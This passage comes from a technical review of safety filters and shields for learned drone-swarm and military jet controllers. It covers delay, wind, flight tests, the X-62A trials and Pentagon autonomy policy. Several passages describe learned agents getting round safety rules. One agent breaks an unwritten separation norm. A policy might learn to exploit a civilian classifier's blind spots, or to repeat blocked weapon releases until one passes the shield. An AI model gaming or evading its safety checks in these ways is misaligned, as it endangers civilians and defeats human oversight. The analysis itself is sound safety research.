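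2. The labels respect the limit, so ν can't be larger than this difference, or √2 times the difference for a pair of drones.
3. If ν never exceeds some value ν̄, then the barrier h never falls below −ν̄/α. At that point the filter's condition requires h to rise at a rate of ν̄, so a policy that misses the condition by ν̄ still keeps h from falling further.
4. The barrier includes a margin ρ, so a collision requires h to fall below −ρ. There is no collision as long as ν stays below αρ.

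In the velocity experiments, α was 3 per second, and ρ was 7.5 centimetres for obstacles and 20 centimetres for pairs of drones. The policy can therefore exceed the limit at every step by almost 0.225 metres per second towards an obstacle, or 0.6 metres per second towards another drone, without the errors building up into a collision.

Training only makes ν small on average, so the researchers turn the result into a probability. For each constraint and each time step,

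P(collision) ≤ C · E[ν²] / (αρ)²

where E[ν²] is the average of ν² over the states labelled in training. C comes from a coverage assumption, which is that the team in flight visits no group of states more than C times as often as training samples it.

This bound is very loose at the measured values. For one policy with five drones, the root-mean-square value of ν was about 0.05 metres per second, and C for obstacles was at most 0.83. The bound for one obstacle is then about 4 per cent per time step. The sum over steps reaches 100 per cent after roughly 25 steps, or just over a second of flight, although only 0.7 per cent of this policy's episodes had a collision. The bound is still a useful guide to what matters, and across 21 policies, a lower training loss usually went with fewer collisions.

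The coverage assumption is also the part most likely to fail when conditions change. Sixteen drones flying a policy with the same training loss had collisions in 16.3 per cent of episodes. The loss depends only on states sampled in training, so it did not reflect the more crowded states the larger team reached.

A drone also can't always determine the right label from its sensors. In the earlier example of two drones 3 metres apart, the central filter lets drone A approach at 0.25 metres per second if B's policy also proposes approaching, and at 0.75 if it proposes hovering. A's sensors don't detect B's proposed action, so A's policy can't match both labels. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore also penalize a drone for exceeding its own half of the pair's limit. They prove that two velocity-controlled drones never collide if each always keeps its excess below αρ/2.

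For drones that control their acceleration, the proof has an extra term that grows with the time between commands and could use up most of the margin in these experiments. The researchers therefore measured these drones' safety instead of relying on the proof.

All the real flights used acceleration policies. Three or five Crazyflies flew at a fixed height without a filter, while a motion-capture system supplied their positions and a laptop computed their commands. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other, two drones touched in a narrow opening between obstacles. Gadipudi and colleagues traced the contact to the policy's commands, not to errors in following them. If the flights were independent and equally difficult, the true failure rate could be as high as about 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

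### Keep the filter or train it in

The main argument for keeping a filter is that its guarantee holds for any policy, as long as the model is right and the filter always has a solution. Markgraf and colleagues add that the guarantee holds during training as well as in flight. *Learning When to Act* (2026) also favors keeping the shield, based on tests with a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor. Its policies learn both what command to issue and when to issue a new one. With the shield and its penalty removed, the quadrotor had to update its commands more often (every 0.22 seconds on average instead of 0.28) and was less stable. The paper concludes that the reward alone can't replace the shield.

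Drones that keep the filter on in flight need computing time to run it and, if the filter is central, a link to every teammate. The policy may also depend on the filter, so if the filter fails in flight, the team could be left with a worse controller than one trained without any protection.

Without a filter, the drones can fly in larger teams with no communication and little computing. But the evidence for their safety then applies only to the network and conditions that the developers tested, so a retrained network needs new tests. There is also no protection if someone tampers with the network. A filter could also have prevented the collision in the hardware flights by slowing the two drones as they approached each other.

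The computing times reported by Gadipudi and colleagues are an argument against a central filter, but a weaker one against filters in general. Wang and colleagues' split constraints need no central program, although the drones move more slowly near each other. An engineer can also train a policy to need few corrections and still leave the filter on, as Yang and colleagues did for their best result.

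Gadipudi and colleagues plan to have each drone monitor its own excess ν in flight and to use the readings to decide which states need more training. The monitoring takes only simple arithmetic. Correcting the command for a single constraint takes hardly more, because a formula gives the corrected command directly, but a drone with several neighbours still has to solve an optimisation program.

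## 2026: Delay, limited thrust and sensing error in real swarms

The proofs for shields and barrier filters assume that each drone has its neighbours' current positions, can brake as hard as the filter requires and moves exactly as commanded. Outdoors, none of these assumptions holds exactly, and a small error in one can use up the whole safety margin.

Suppose two drones fly in line at 5 metres per second, 2.5 metres apart, with a 2-metre minimum. The gap is not shrinking, so a central barrier filter permits this. Then the leader's filter stops it at the edge of a keep-out zone, and the follower brakes equally hard 0.1 seconds later. If v is the speed, a the deceleration and τ the delay, the stopping distances are:

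leader: v²/2a

follower: vτ + v²/2a

The follower travels vτ = 0.5 metres further than the leader, which uses up the whole margin. The deceleration cancels out, so harder braking by both drones would not help. With a delay of 0.2 seconds they would stop 1.5 metres apart, and with 0.5 seconds the follower would hit the leader. In the Crazyflie tests by Choi and colleagues, each drone received a new command every 0.1 seconds, so one missed update would cause the delay in the example.

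### How old a neighbour's position is

When drones share one radio channel, the delay grows with the size of the swarm. Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated swarms of 25 to 100 drones that take turns to transmit. Each drone has a 5-millisecond slot, during which the others measure its distance and direction. A full round therefore takes 0.125 seconds with 25 drones and 0.5 seconds with 100. Just before a drone's next turn, its neighbours' latest measurement of it is almost one round old.

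The simulated drones fly through a gate 2.31 metres wide to a shared goal, at up to 8 metres per second. A routing program, not a learned policy, proposes each drone's velocity. A barrier filter with Wang and colleagues' split constraints is set to keep the drones 0.7 metres apart. They collide at 0.3 metres, so a collision requires a position error of more than 0.4 metres. At a closing speed of 0.8 metres per second, a position measurement is off by 0.4 metres after half a second. The first contacts happened at 4 to 5 metres per second, where the error reaches 0.4 metres in 0.1 seconds or less.

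No drones collided in 250 runs with frames of up to 0.125 seconds. With frames of 0.25 seconds, 7 per cent of drones collided in swarms of 25, 48 per cent in swarms of 50 and 95 per cent in swarms of 100. When the researchers removed the delay but kept the measurement errors, no drones collided at any of these sizes.

Each drone can reduce the delay's effect by predicting where its neighbours are now. The table shows the share of drones that collided for each method of estimating neighbours' positions.

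| Position estimate | 50 drones, 0.25 s frame | 100 drones, 0.5 s frame |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement with no delay | 0% | 0% |
| Last measurement, uncorrected | 48% | 100% |
| Velocity from the last two measurements | 84% | 100% |
| Line fitted to the last four measurements | 3% | 83% |
| Velocity that the routing program would propose | 92% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 0% | 9% |

Two position measurements are not enough to estimate velocity because each has an error of about 10 centimetres. Taken one 0.125-second frame apart, they give a velocity that is typically wrong by 1.1 metres per second. The routing prediction fails because it assumes that neighbours fly as the shared routing program proposes, but congestion and the filters hold them to about half that speed. Every drone then yields to neighbours that are not where it predicted, and the swarm gets stuck. A learned team that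 predicts its teammates from their shared policy could make the same mistake whenever a shield overrides one of them.

A frame length was tolerable if at most 5 per cent of drones collided. The fitted line extended the longest tolerable frame by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and the neural network by about 2.3. These factors are optimistic because the simulation drew a new measurement error every 10 milliseconds, so the errors partly averaged out. A real receiver keeps one measurement until the next frame. When the researchers held each error for a whole frame, the longest tolerable frame for 100 drones without prediction fell from 0.125 seconds to under 0.1 seconds. Both predictors extended it to about 0.175 seconds, so the neural network no longer did better than the fitted line.

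Prediction helped only in the filter. With two gates and 50 drones, 35 per cent collided without prediction, 35 per cent when only the routing program used it and 0.4 per cent when only the filter did. The routing program needs only an estimate of how crowded the nearby area is, and old positions barely bias that estimate. Li and colleagues' pursuit network uses each teammate's predicted path as an input, so it may be more sensitive to delay. *Safe Distributed Control of Multi-Robot Systems with Communication Delays* (Ballotta and Talak, 2024) had already put a predictor in front of a learned barrier, but the motion it proposed before filtering ignored neighbours, so only the filter could use the prediction.

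### Why a wider margin made a gate less safe

A simpler response to delay is to keep the drones further apart. Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried this with 50 drones and a 0.25-second frame. Raising the filter's minimum distance from 0.7 to 0.9 metres increased the share of drones that collided from 48 to 72 per cent. At 1.3 metres, 63 per cent still collided.

The gate explains the increase. Allowing for the drones' own width, three can fit through abreast when spaced 0.7 metres apart, but only two at 1.3 metres. Drones crowding towards the gate can't keep the wider spacing, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, and the filter relaxes its constraints by the smallest amount that gives one. The filter did this in 1 per cent of the drones' control steps with the original distance and in 12 per cent with the widest. The relaxation happens where the crowd is densest, which is where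 a collision is most likely.

The simulation lets drones keep flying after a collision, so the shares show where the danger starts but not how many drones a real swarm would lose. The simulated drones also follow velocity commands instantly and stay in one plane.

### Messages over a real radio

Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a different safety check outdoors, on eight quadrotors with satellite positioning. Every half second, each drone does the following:

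1. It computes a box that contains every position it could reach in the next 4 seconds, given its velocity and the errors in its measurements.
2. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
3. It compares its own box with those it receives. If two overlap, it brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The drones took about 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average to deliver a message in the first round of tests, and the slowest message in the second round took 2.8 seconds. On average, each drone received only about 60 per cent of the messages it should have. The system can tolerate these delays and losses because each box covers the next 4 seconds, so even the slowest message was usable for more than a second after it arrived. If losses were independent, a drone would miss five consecutive messages from a neighbour about 1 per cent of the time, but interference and jamming tend to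 cause losses in clusters, which makes long gaps more likely.

At 5 metres per second, each drone's box extends 20 metres ahead, so the two drones in the opening example would trigger the check and stop. The test mission kept the drones slow and far enough apart to avoid this. When the ground station ordered all of them to the same point during the mission, they braked in time, and Phillips and colleagues report no collisions. If each of the six eight-drone flights counts as one independent trial, the true collision rate could still be as high as 39 per cent per flight, at 95 per cent confidence.

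The radio limits the size of such a swarm far more than the computer does. Phillips and colleagues calculate that a Raspberry Pi, the small computer on each drone, could in theory check the boxes from almost 4,000 drones every half second. In *SwarmNxt* (2026), an open-source platform for aerial swarms, six drones using a path planner instead of a filter flew for about two hours in total without a collision and lost only 0.2 per cent of their messages.

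### When a drone cannot brake hard enough

If the leader in the opening example brakes at 5 metres per second squared and a heavier follower manages only 4.5, the follower needs 0.28 metres more to stop, on top of the half metre from the delay. A filter's calculations therefore have to use the acceleration each drone can actually achieve, which a payload or a weak battery may reduce.

Rahmadiansah varied this acceleration limit for one simulated quadrotor flying past three fixed obstacles. At 0.75 metres per second squared or more, the filter always had a solution and the drone stayed out of the protected zones. At 0.5, the filter had no solution for about 3.5 seconds of the 22-second flight, and the drone went 1.42 metres into a protected zone, almost as far as with no filter. The zones extended only 0.7 metres beyond where the obstacle's surface would be, so a real drone would have crashed.

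During those 3.5 seconds, the simulation used the original controller's command, reduced to fit the acceleration limit. This fallback gives no protection when the drone needs it. The unsafe flight also followed the planned route more closely than any of the safe filtered flights, so it would have ranked best on route-following alone.

Larger swarms can run out of safe commands even when the acceleration limit stays the same. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) simulated drones that had to form a pattern after some of them had failed. All 720 runs without a safety filter had collisions, while drones overlapped in only 5 of the 21,088 runs with one, by less than 1 per cent of a drone's diameter. In four of these five runs, swarms of 150 or 300 drones had jammed and the filter repeatedly found no safe move. The fifth had 34 drones and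 four times the usual measurement noise. The filter made the swarm 14 to 23 per cent slower to form its pattern, and the paper leaves a filter that stays safe in jams as an open problem.

Kim and colleagues compared two ways of checking whether braking would keep simulated robots apart. A check on distance alone gave a median warning of 0.10 to 0.15 seconds before a breach. Adding a limit on closing speed raised this to 0.85 seconds. The longer warning matters with radios like those used by Phillips and colleagues, where messages usually took more than 0.15 seconds to arrive.

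### Position error affects some rules more than others

If each drone's position may be wrong by 1.5 metres, the error that Phillips and colleagues allowed for satellite positioning, two drones can be 3 metres closer than they appear. A filter would have to keep their measured distance above 5 metres to guarantee a 2-metre separation. Laboratory tests rarely involve errors this large. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) tested a learned policy and a filter on six Crazyflies, adding artificial position errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre.

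Drones can avoid each other without knowing where they are on the map if they can measure their relative positions. In *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025), researchers switched off satellite positioning for three hovering drones to imitate jamming. The drones kept their formation and did not collide, but the group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 metres per second. A filter that keeps drones apart could still work during such a drift, while one that enforces a keep-out zone could fail because the zone is fixed to the ground.

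### Wind and wrong models

A robust barrier filter allows for a limited error in the model. Take the two drones from the earlier section, 3 metres apart with a 2-metre minimum and α = 0.5 per second. The ordinary filter lets them close at 0.5 metres per second. If wind can push them together at up to 0.2, the robust filter has to subtract that amount:

permitted closing speed = 0.5h − 0.2

This leaves an allowed closing speed of 0.3 metres per second when the drones are 3 metres apart, and zero at 2.4 metres. In still air they stay at least 2.4 metres apart, which is 40 centimetres more than the required 2 metres. If wind pushes them together at 0.3 metres per second, they can drift to 1.8 metres apart, and the guarantee fails by 20 centimetres.

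Yago Nieto and colleagues estimate the wind during flight instead of fixing a limit in advance. Each drone compares its measured acceleration with the acceleration its model predicts and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates. The filter tightens each pair's constraint in proportion to that uncertainty, so it is stricter where the drones have little data.

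In the simulation, six quadrotors swapped positions in a wind that varied from place to place, with a required separation of 1.16 metres. Without a filter, the smallest distance between them was 1.109 metres. An ordinary filter that used the wind estimate but ignored its uncertainty kept them at least 1.176 metres apart, and the robust filter kept them at least 1.254 metres apart. The robust filter's extra margin worked as designed, but the test does not show that the drones needed it, because both filters met the requirement.

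The guarantee also weakens as the team grows, because the proof adds up the probabilities that each drone's uncertainty estimate is wrong. If that probability is 1 per cent per drone, the guarantee holds with at least 94 per cent probability for six drones, but for a hundred the bound falls to zero. The guarantee also requires a single optimisation program for the whole team to have a solution at every moment. Yago Nieto and colleagues have not yet tested the method in flight.

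Other filters, studied on a single drone, adapt as its model changes. *LBA-CBF* (2026) compares the recent motion of a Crazyflie with 250,000 possible combinations of sideways force. It kept the drone clear of an obstacle while a payload swung beneath it, and the researchers then cut the rope in flight to change the forces abruptly. In *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026), adaptive filters kept a simulated quadrotor safe despite an inaccurate model, but its path oscillated because the controller and the filter were adjusting at the same time. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies a similar idea to backup manoeuvres when a drone's drag, mass and inertia are uncertain, and demonstrates it on a model quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

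### Between two updates

A drone flying at 5 metres per second moves 2 centimetres between filter updates at 250 updates per second, half a metre at 10 updates per second, and 2.5 metres in the half-second cycle used by Phillips and colleagues.

A safety filter can update quickly on a single aircraft. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* (2022), a filter on a small onboard computer took about 0.35 milliseconds to run. When a human pilot flew the drone towards a virtual barrier at 104 kilometres per hour, the filter stopped it 1.7 metres short. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) ran a more detailed filter on board 250 times a second. The drone flew past fixed obstacles in three flights without a collision.

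The software can also miss its deadline. Phillips and colleagues gave each drone 5 milliseconds to compute its box, but in the first tests the computation took up to 16. The program refined the box in rounds, each about twice as long as the last, and started a new round whenever any time remained. The researchers cut the longest computation to 5.3 milliseconds by predicting how long the next round would take.

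### What has flown

Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarms and other robot teams. Only 8 per cent included an outdoor experiment, and 1 per cent flew more than three drones outdoors. The table includes two flight tests not described above. In *MROPE* (2026), four Crazyflies followed a ground robot around obstacles. Their filter plans several steps ahead, which was too demanding for their onboard computers. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), ten drones flew in a flock while an eleventh, the intruder, flew towards its centre.

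| Test | Drones | Place | Source of positions | Safety check on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and colleagues | 8 | Outdoors | Onboard satellite positioning | Yes |
| *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* | 10 and an intruder | Outdoors | Ground station | No formal filter |
| *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* | 6 | Indoors | External tracking | No |
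| *MROPE* | 4 | Indoors | Motion capture | No |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 | Indoors | Motion capture | No |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | 3 or 5 | Indoors | Motion capture | No filter in flight |
| *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* | 1 | Indoors | Motion capture | Yes |
| *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones* | 1 | Outdoors | Onboard sensors | Yes |

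*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports another test, in which one Crazyflie flew past five other moving quadrotors while the filter ran on a separate computer. The researchers call it a demonstration rather than a statistical comparison.

These tests fall well short of a large outdoor swarm facing an opponent. None of them combined a learned policy, a formal safety check and a team flying outdoors. The learned policies with filters were flown indoors, with external tracking supplying positions and a ground computer running the filters. The largest outdoor team with a formal check had eight drones and flew a scripted mission with no opponent. The swarms of 50 or more drones in this section flew only in simulation.

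The outdoor tests with an adversary had no formal filter. The intruder in the flocking experiment flew towards the middle of the group, and Li and colleagues' two pursuers chased a single evader. The check by Phillips and colleagues would detect an intruder only if it broadcast its own box.

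## Late 2026: What a shield could and could not bound in an armed swarm

The best-documented military trials of learned flight control used single fighter jets, not swarms, first in a simulator and later in the air. But in one trial, a learned pilot broke a safety norm that nobody had written into its simulator. The later flights show how engineers limited a network they could not interpret.

### From a simulator to a fighter jet

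In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged a simulated duel between an experienced F-16 pilot and an AI agent from Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland. The agent had already beaten those of seven other companies, and it won 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Colonel Dan Javorsek, who ran the programme, noted that it won "in this limited environment". Potomac Officers Club's *Heron Systems' AI Algorithm Tops DARPA's Virtual Aerial Combat Competition* reported that the event's commentators pointed out that the agent had perfect information, which is unlikely in the field.

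*Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, from the Center for Public Integrity, describes the agent's tactics. The agent turned towards its opponent at once, flew straight at it while firing its gun, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet. In training, Air Force and Navy pilots normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face each other head-on. The distance prevents accidents and keeps pilots clear of debris from aircraft shot down at close range. The tactic worked in the simulator, where the agent scored 213 kills against other agents and died 16 times. Evidently nothing in the contest enforced the 500-foot norm, so the agent's training gave it no incentive to keep that distance.

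Some designs are a little easier to follow. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist's agent that switches between several policies, each specialised for one aspect of a fight. An observer can see which policy is active, but not why it produces a particular turn.

DARPA then moved learned agents onto the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In the first flights, in December 2022, the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. In September 2023 the jet flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. At that speed an aircraft covers 2,000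 feet in just over a second.

A much older system of "safety trips" protected these flights. According to The Air Current, the trips monitor over 200 limits on the X-62A. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the jet and hands it to a safety pilot. The system had already proven itself in the late 1990s, and the Air Force Test Pilot School, which flies the X-62A, did not change it for the learned agents. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flight. The safety trips work like the wrappers that switch to a backup controller, although nothing in The Air Current's account suggests that engineers computed the limits from a formal specification.

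Before the live dogfights, the team also had to add a rule against overloading the aircraft's structure. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the team's simulations had included nothing on how "not to break the airplane". He said the pilots on board never had to take control from the agent in the run-up to the dogfights.

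DARPA also claims that the agents broke no training rules in the dogfights, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. That is a good record, but the agents, the added rules and the safety trips produced it together. The flights also left out much of what an armed swarm would meet, such as the real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents listed in *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

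### A barrier filter on the same jet

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, put a barrier filter on the X-62A. They believe it was the first on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The filter needs a model of the jet, a safety function h that is positive inside the limits, and a backup manoeuvre such as a return to level flight. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state over the next T seconds and computes

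h_I = min( the lowest h along the simulated path, h_b at its end )

where h_b is positive or zero in a small set of states that the backup manoeuvre never leaves. As long as h_I is not negative, the jet can still get back to safety without crossing a limit on the way.

Suppose the jet is at 1,100 metres, descending at 50 metres per second towards a floor of 1,000 metres. If the backup manoeuvre pulls up at 20 metres per second squared, the jet loses another 50²/(2 × 20) = 62.5 metres, so h_I, the remaining margin above the floor, is 37.5 metres. Near the limit, the filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command. The weight on the backup rises from 0, which leaves the pilot's command unchanged, to 1, which replaces it. Blending avoids the optimisation program that most barrier filters solve.

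In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, the filter supervised a human pilot, who in some scenarios deliberately tried to break the limits. Such a pilot is a fair stand-in for an arbitrary network, because the filter only receives commands. The limits held every time, but if the scenarios were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The limits covered g-forces, altitude and a geofence (a boundary on the map), all of which depend only on the jet's own state and not on other aircraft or targets.

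Work with learned controllers has relied more on simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter around a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of the X-62A. The researchers designed the filter on a simpler model and tuned its settings to prevent violations on the detailed one.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network flies as wingman to a lead aircraft. As well as a wrapper around the network, the plan relies on scenarios prepared in advance, clear weather, enough spare distance for a safety pilot to recover, and a lead aircraft that manoeuvres within reasonable limits, which an enemy would not do.

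### Swarm programmes, and who pays for shields

Newer programmes involve groups of aircraft. Through its AIR programme, DARPA plans to research air combat with several agents that each observe only part of the situation. The Air Force expects to field, within a decade, more than a thousand Collaborative Combat Aircraft intended to fly with crewed fighters.

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The office leading the project can already influence testing priorities and funding recommendations for autonomous systems, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command, Vincent reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous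 Warfare Command* (2026).

None of these accounts describes a fielded swarm that runs a formally derived shield or barrier filter. This is only weak evidence that no such swarm exists, since militaries keep such details secret. Hefron would not even say who won the first dogfights, because the results are classified.

Military agencies have funded some of this research. The Office of Naval Research supported ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' work on shields through its Science of AI programme. Gadipudi and colleagues list the same office, DARPA's TIAMAT project, the Army Research Laboratory and the Army Research Office among their funders.

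The Air Force Research Laboratory's Safe Autonomy Team works on wrappers and on moving learned controllers from simulation to flight tests, according to the author biographies in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026). The Army funded *RL-STPA* (2026) under a contract on trust in machine learning for armaments. *RL-STPA* adapts a hazard analysis method to help engineers find ways a learned policy could cause harm, but it does not block actions in flight.

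### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets Pentagon policy on weapons that can select and engage targets without further human input. The Pentagon issued it in 2012, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a yearly review after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new text, so the 2023 version is the latest known.

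According to the summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the 2023 text calls for testing and evaluation, and for humans to be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request operator input. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms or the mission calls for a new review. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that commanders must also follow the law of war, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules.

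Some defensive weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption that matters for swarms covers operator-supervised systems that defend deployed drones against materiel targets (objects, not people), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The revision lengthened the guidance from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development.

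None of these provisions requires a mathematical proof or mentions a shield, but a wrapper could help meet several of them. A geofence turns the area limit into a rule that a program can check, and the wrapper can hand over to an operator as its fallback.

A shield fits the directive's central concern less well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version aims to minimise failures that lead to "unintended engagements", which it defines as force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The causes it lists include jamming, spoofing (false signals) and decoys. A shield's specification can refer only to quantities the drone measures or stores, which do not include the commander's intention. Engineers have to translate that intention into such quantities, and much of the dispute about shields concerns what the translation leaves out.

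### The case for a wrapper

Supporters argue that the bound holds whatever the network does, and that engineers can check a small monitor but not a large network. The model behind the monitor need not be detailed. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that engineers could build one from low-resolution satellite images before sending robots into a disaster area. It would not be enough to plan the mission, but it could be enough to identify moves that might break a safety rule.

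The X-62A offers some practical support for the argument. Its developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, sometimes preparing a new version within a day. Nobody could have tested each version as thoroughly as a new aircraft. The safety trips stayed the same, so evidence gathered over two decades applied to every new agent.

A swarm's developers would face the same problem, since they may want to retrain the policy whenever the opponent changes tactics. With a wrapper, the bound carries over to the new network if the model, the rule, the sensor readings and the starting state are right. The new tactics have no such assurance, and the 2023 directive would still require a new review if the algorithm changed substantially.

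Some useful bounds need hardly any sensing. "No more than two releases per flight" is a safety property that a program can enforce with a counter that records zero, one or two releases. Twenty drones under this rule can release at most forty weapons, whatever their networks do. A limit of ten for the whole swarm is harder to enforce, because the drones would have to share a count over the radio. Engineers could instead allot one release each to ten of the drones before take-off, so that each drone enforces its own limit, but the drone nearest the target may then have no release available.

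Similar rules can limit battery use, flight time and operating area. They limit how much harm a bad policy can do, and enforcing them doesn't require working out the policy's goal.

### What a rule's truth depends on

Sceptics reply that a bound covers only the written rule, which the shield evaluates using measured quantities. How much this matters depends on which quantities the rule uses.

| Example rule | What its truth depends on | What can go wrong |
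|---|---|---|
| Never enter the keep-out zone | The drone's own position | Drift, jamming, false satellite signals |
| Never come within 2 metres of another aircraft | Relative position | Old or inaccurate positions, an opponent's movements |
| Never release a weapon on a person marked civilian | A classifier's label | A wrong label |

Engineers can enlarge a keep-out zone by the largest expected position error. With an error of a metre or two, this takes up little extra space. But an opponent who sends false satellite signals can push the error past any margin fixed in advance. The drone then crosses the real boundary while its shield, using the false position, detects no breach.

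The rule also covers only the drone, not what it drops. Ignoring air resistance, an unguided load released from a height of 80 metres by a drone flying at 15 metres per second falls for about 4 seconds and travels about 60 metres forward. A drone 50 metres outside the zone and heading towards it could therefore hit a point 10 metres inside without breaking □ ¬zone. Engineers would need a second rule that bans any release predicted to land in the zone, with a margin for error. That rule would depend on height, speed and wind as well as position.

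A separation rule depends on the positions of both aircraft, and an opponent may control one of them. In open sky, a faster and equally agile opponent can always close the gap, so the game that a shield's designers solve has an empty winning region, and no shield can guarantee 500 feet of separation from that opponent. A shield can still restrict the drone's own actions, for example by never letting it turn towards an aircraft closer than a set distance. This rule would have forbidden the Heron agent's head-on passes.

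There is also evidence that correcting actions may be the wrong remedy when positions are uncertain. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways to protect a learned policy for keeping small drones apart when satellite positioning is poor. If two drones appear to be 100 metres apart but the error could be 20 metres, an action filter uses the worst case, 80 metres, and reduces the policy's command if it closes the gap too fast for that distance. An observation filter instead gives the policy the 80-metre figure as input and leaves the command alone.

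In the experiments, action filtering brought a negligible improvement, while observation filtering cut near mid-air collisions by 90 per cent. The paper concludes that a policy that has already learned safe behaviour does better if it keeps control of its actions.

The result counts against action filters, but it doesn't show that observation filters provide the guarantee supporters claim for shields. An observation filter works only if the network responds sensibly to the pessimistic input, so it lacks the independence from the network that made wrappers attractive for opaque policies. The evidence for its safety is a measured collision rate.

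### One civilian in twenty

The third rule in the table can be written as

□ ¬(release and label = civilian)

Suppose the classifier, itself a neural network, misses 5 per cent of civilians, and the policy proposes weapon releases against 100 civilians. The shield blocks 95 of these releases and permits 5. Its log correctly shows no violations, and the proof still holds, because the formula refers to the classifier's label, not to whether the person is actually a civilian.

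Even when the classifier mistakes only 5 per cent of civilians for combatants, civilians can make up a much larger share of the people targeted. If 100 people are in view, 80 of them civilians, and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of the combatants, it clears 18 combatants and 4 civilians for release. If the drones then release on everyone the shield permits, 4 of the 22 people they target are civilians, or 18 per cent. That share rises as combatants become rarer in the crowd.

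Adding drones raises the risk to civilians if any drone may act alone. If ten drones each classify the same civilian once, with an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Ten independent attempts by one drone carry the same risk, so a policy can comply with the rule but defeat its purpose by repeating a blocked proposal until it gets through.

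Engineers can require several clear labels in a row. Three looks would cut the miss rate from one in twenty to one in 8,000 if their errors were independent, but they rarely are. If the classifier misses a person because it is dark or a wall hides half the body, the second and third looks will probably miss the person too, and the rate stays close to one in twenty.

Training can make this worse. Suppose the classifier misses 32 per cent of civilians seen from directly above and 2 per cent from other angles, and one test picture in ten shows a person from above. The average miss rate is 0.1 × 32 + 0.9 × 2 = 5 per cent. If the reward favours completed releases and nothing in training penalises harm to misclassified people, the policy may learn to approach from above because the shield blocks it less often there, even if it represents nothing about civilians. The miss rate in flight would then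 be nearly one in three.

A better classifier would improve the shield, but its remaining error would still have to be estimated statistically, and shields were meant to replace that kind of evidence. Designers could include the miss rate in the shield's model and set a limit on the total risk. That limit would be only as reliable as the estimate of the miss rate where the drones fly, and the people there may differ in clothes, posture and surroundings from those in the test images.

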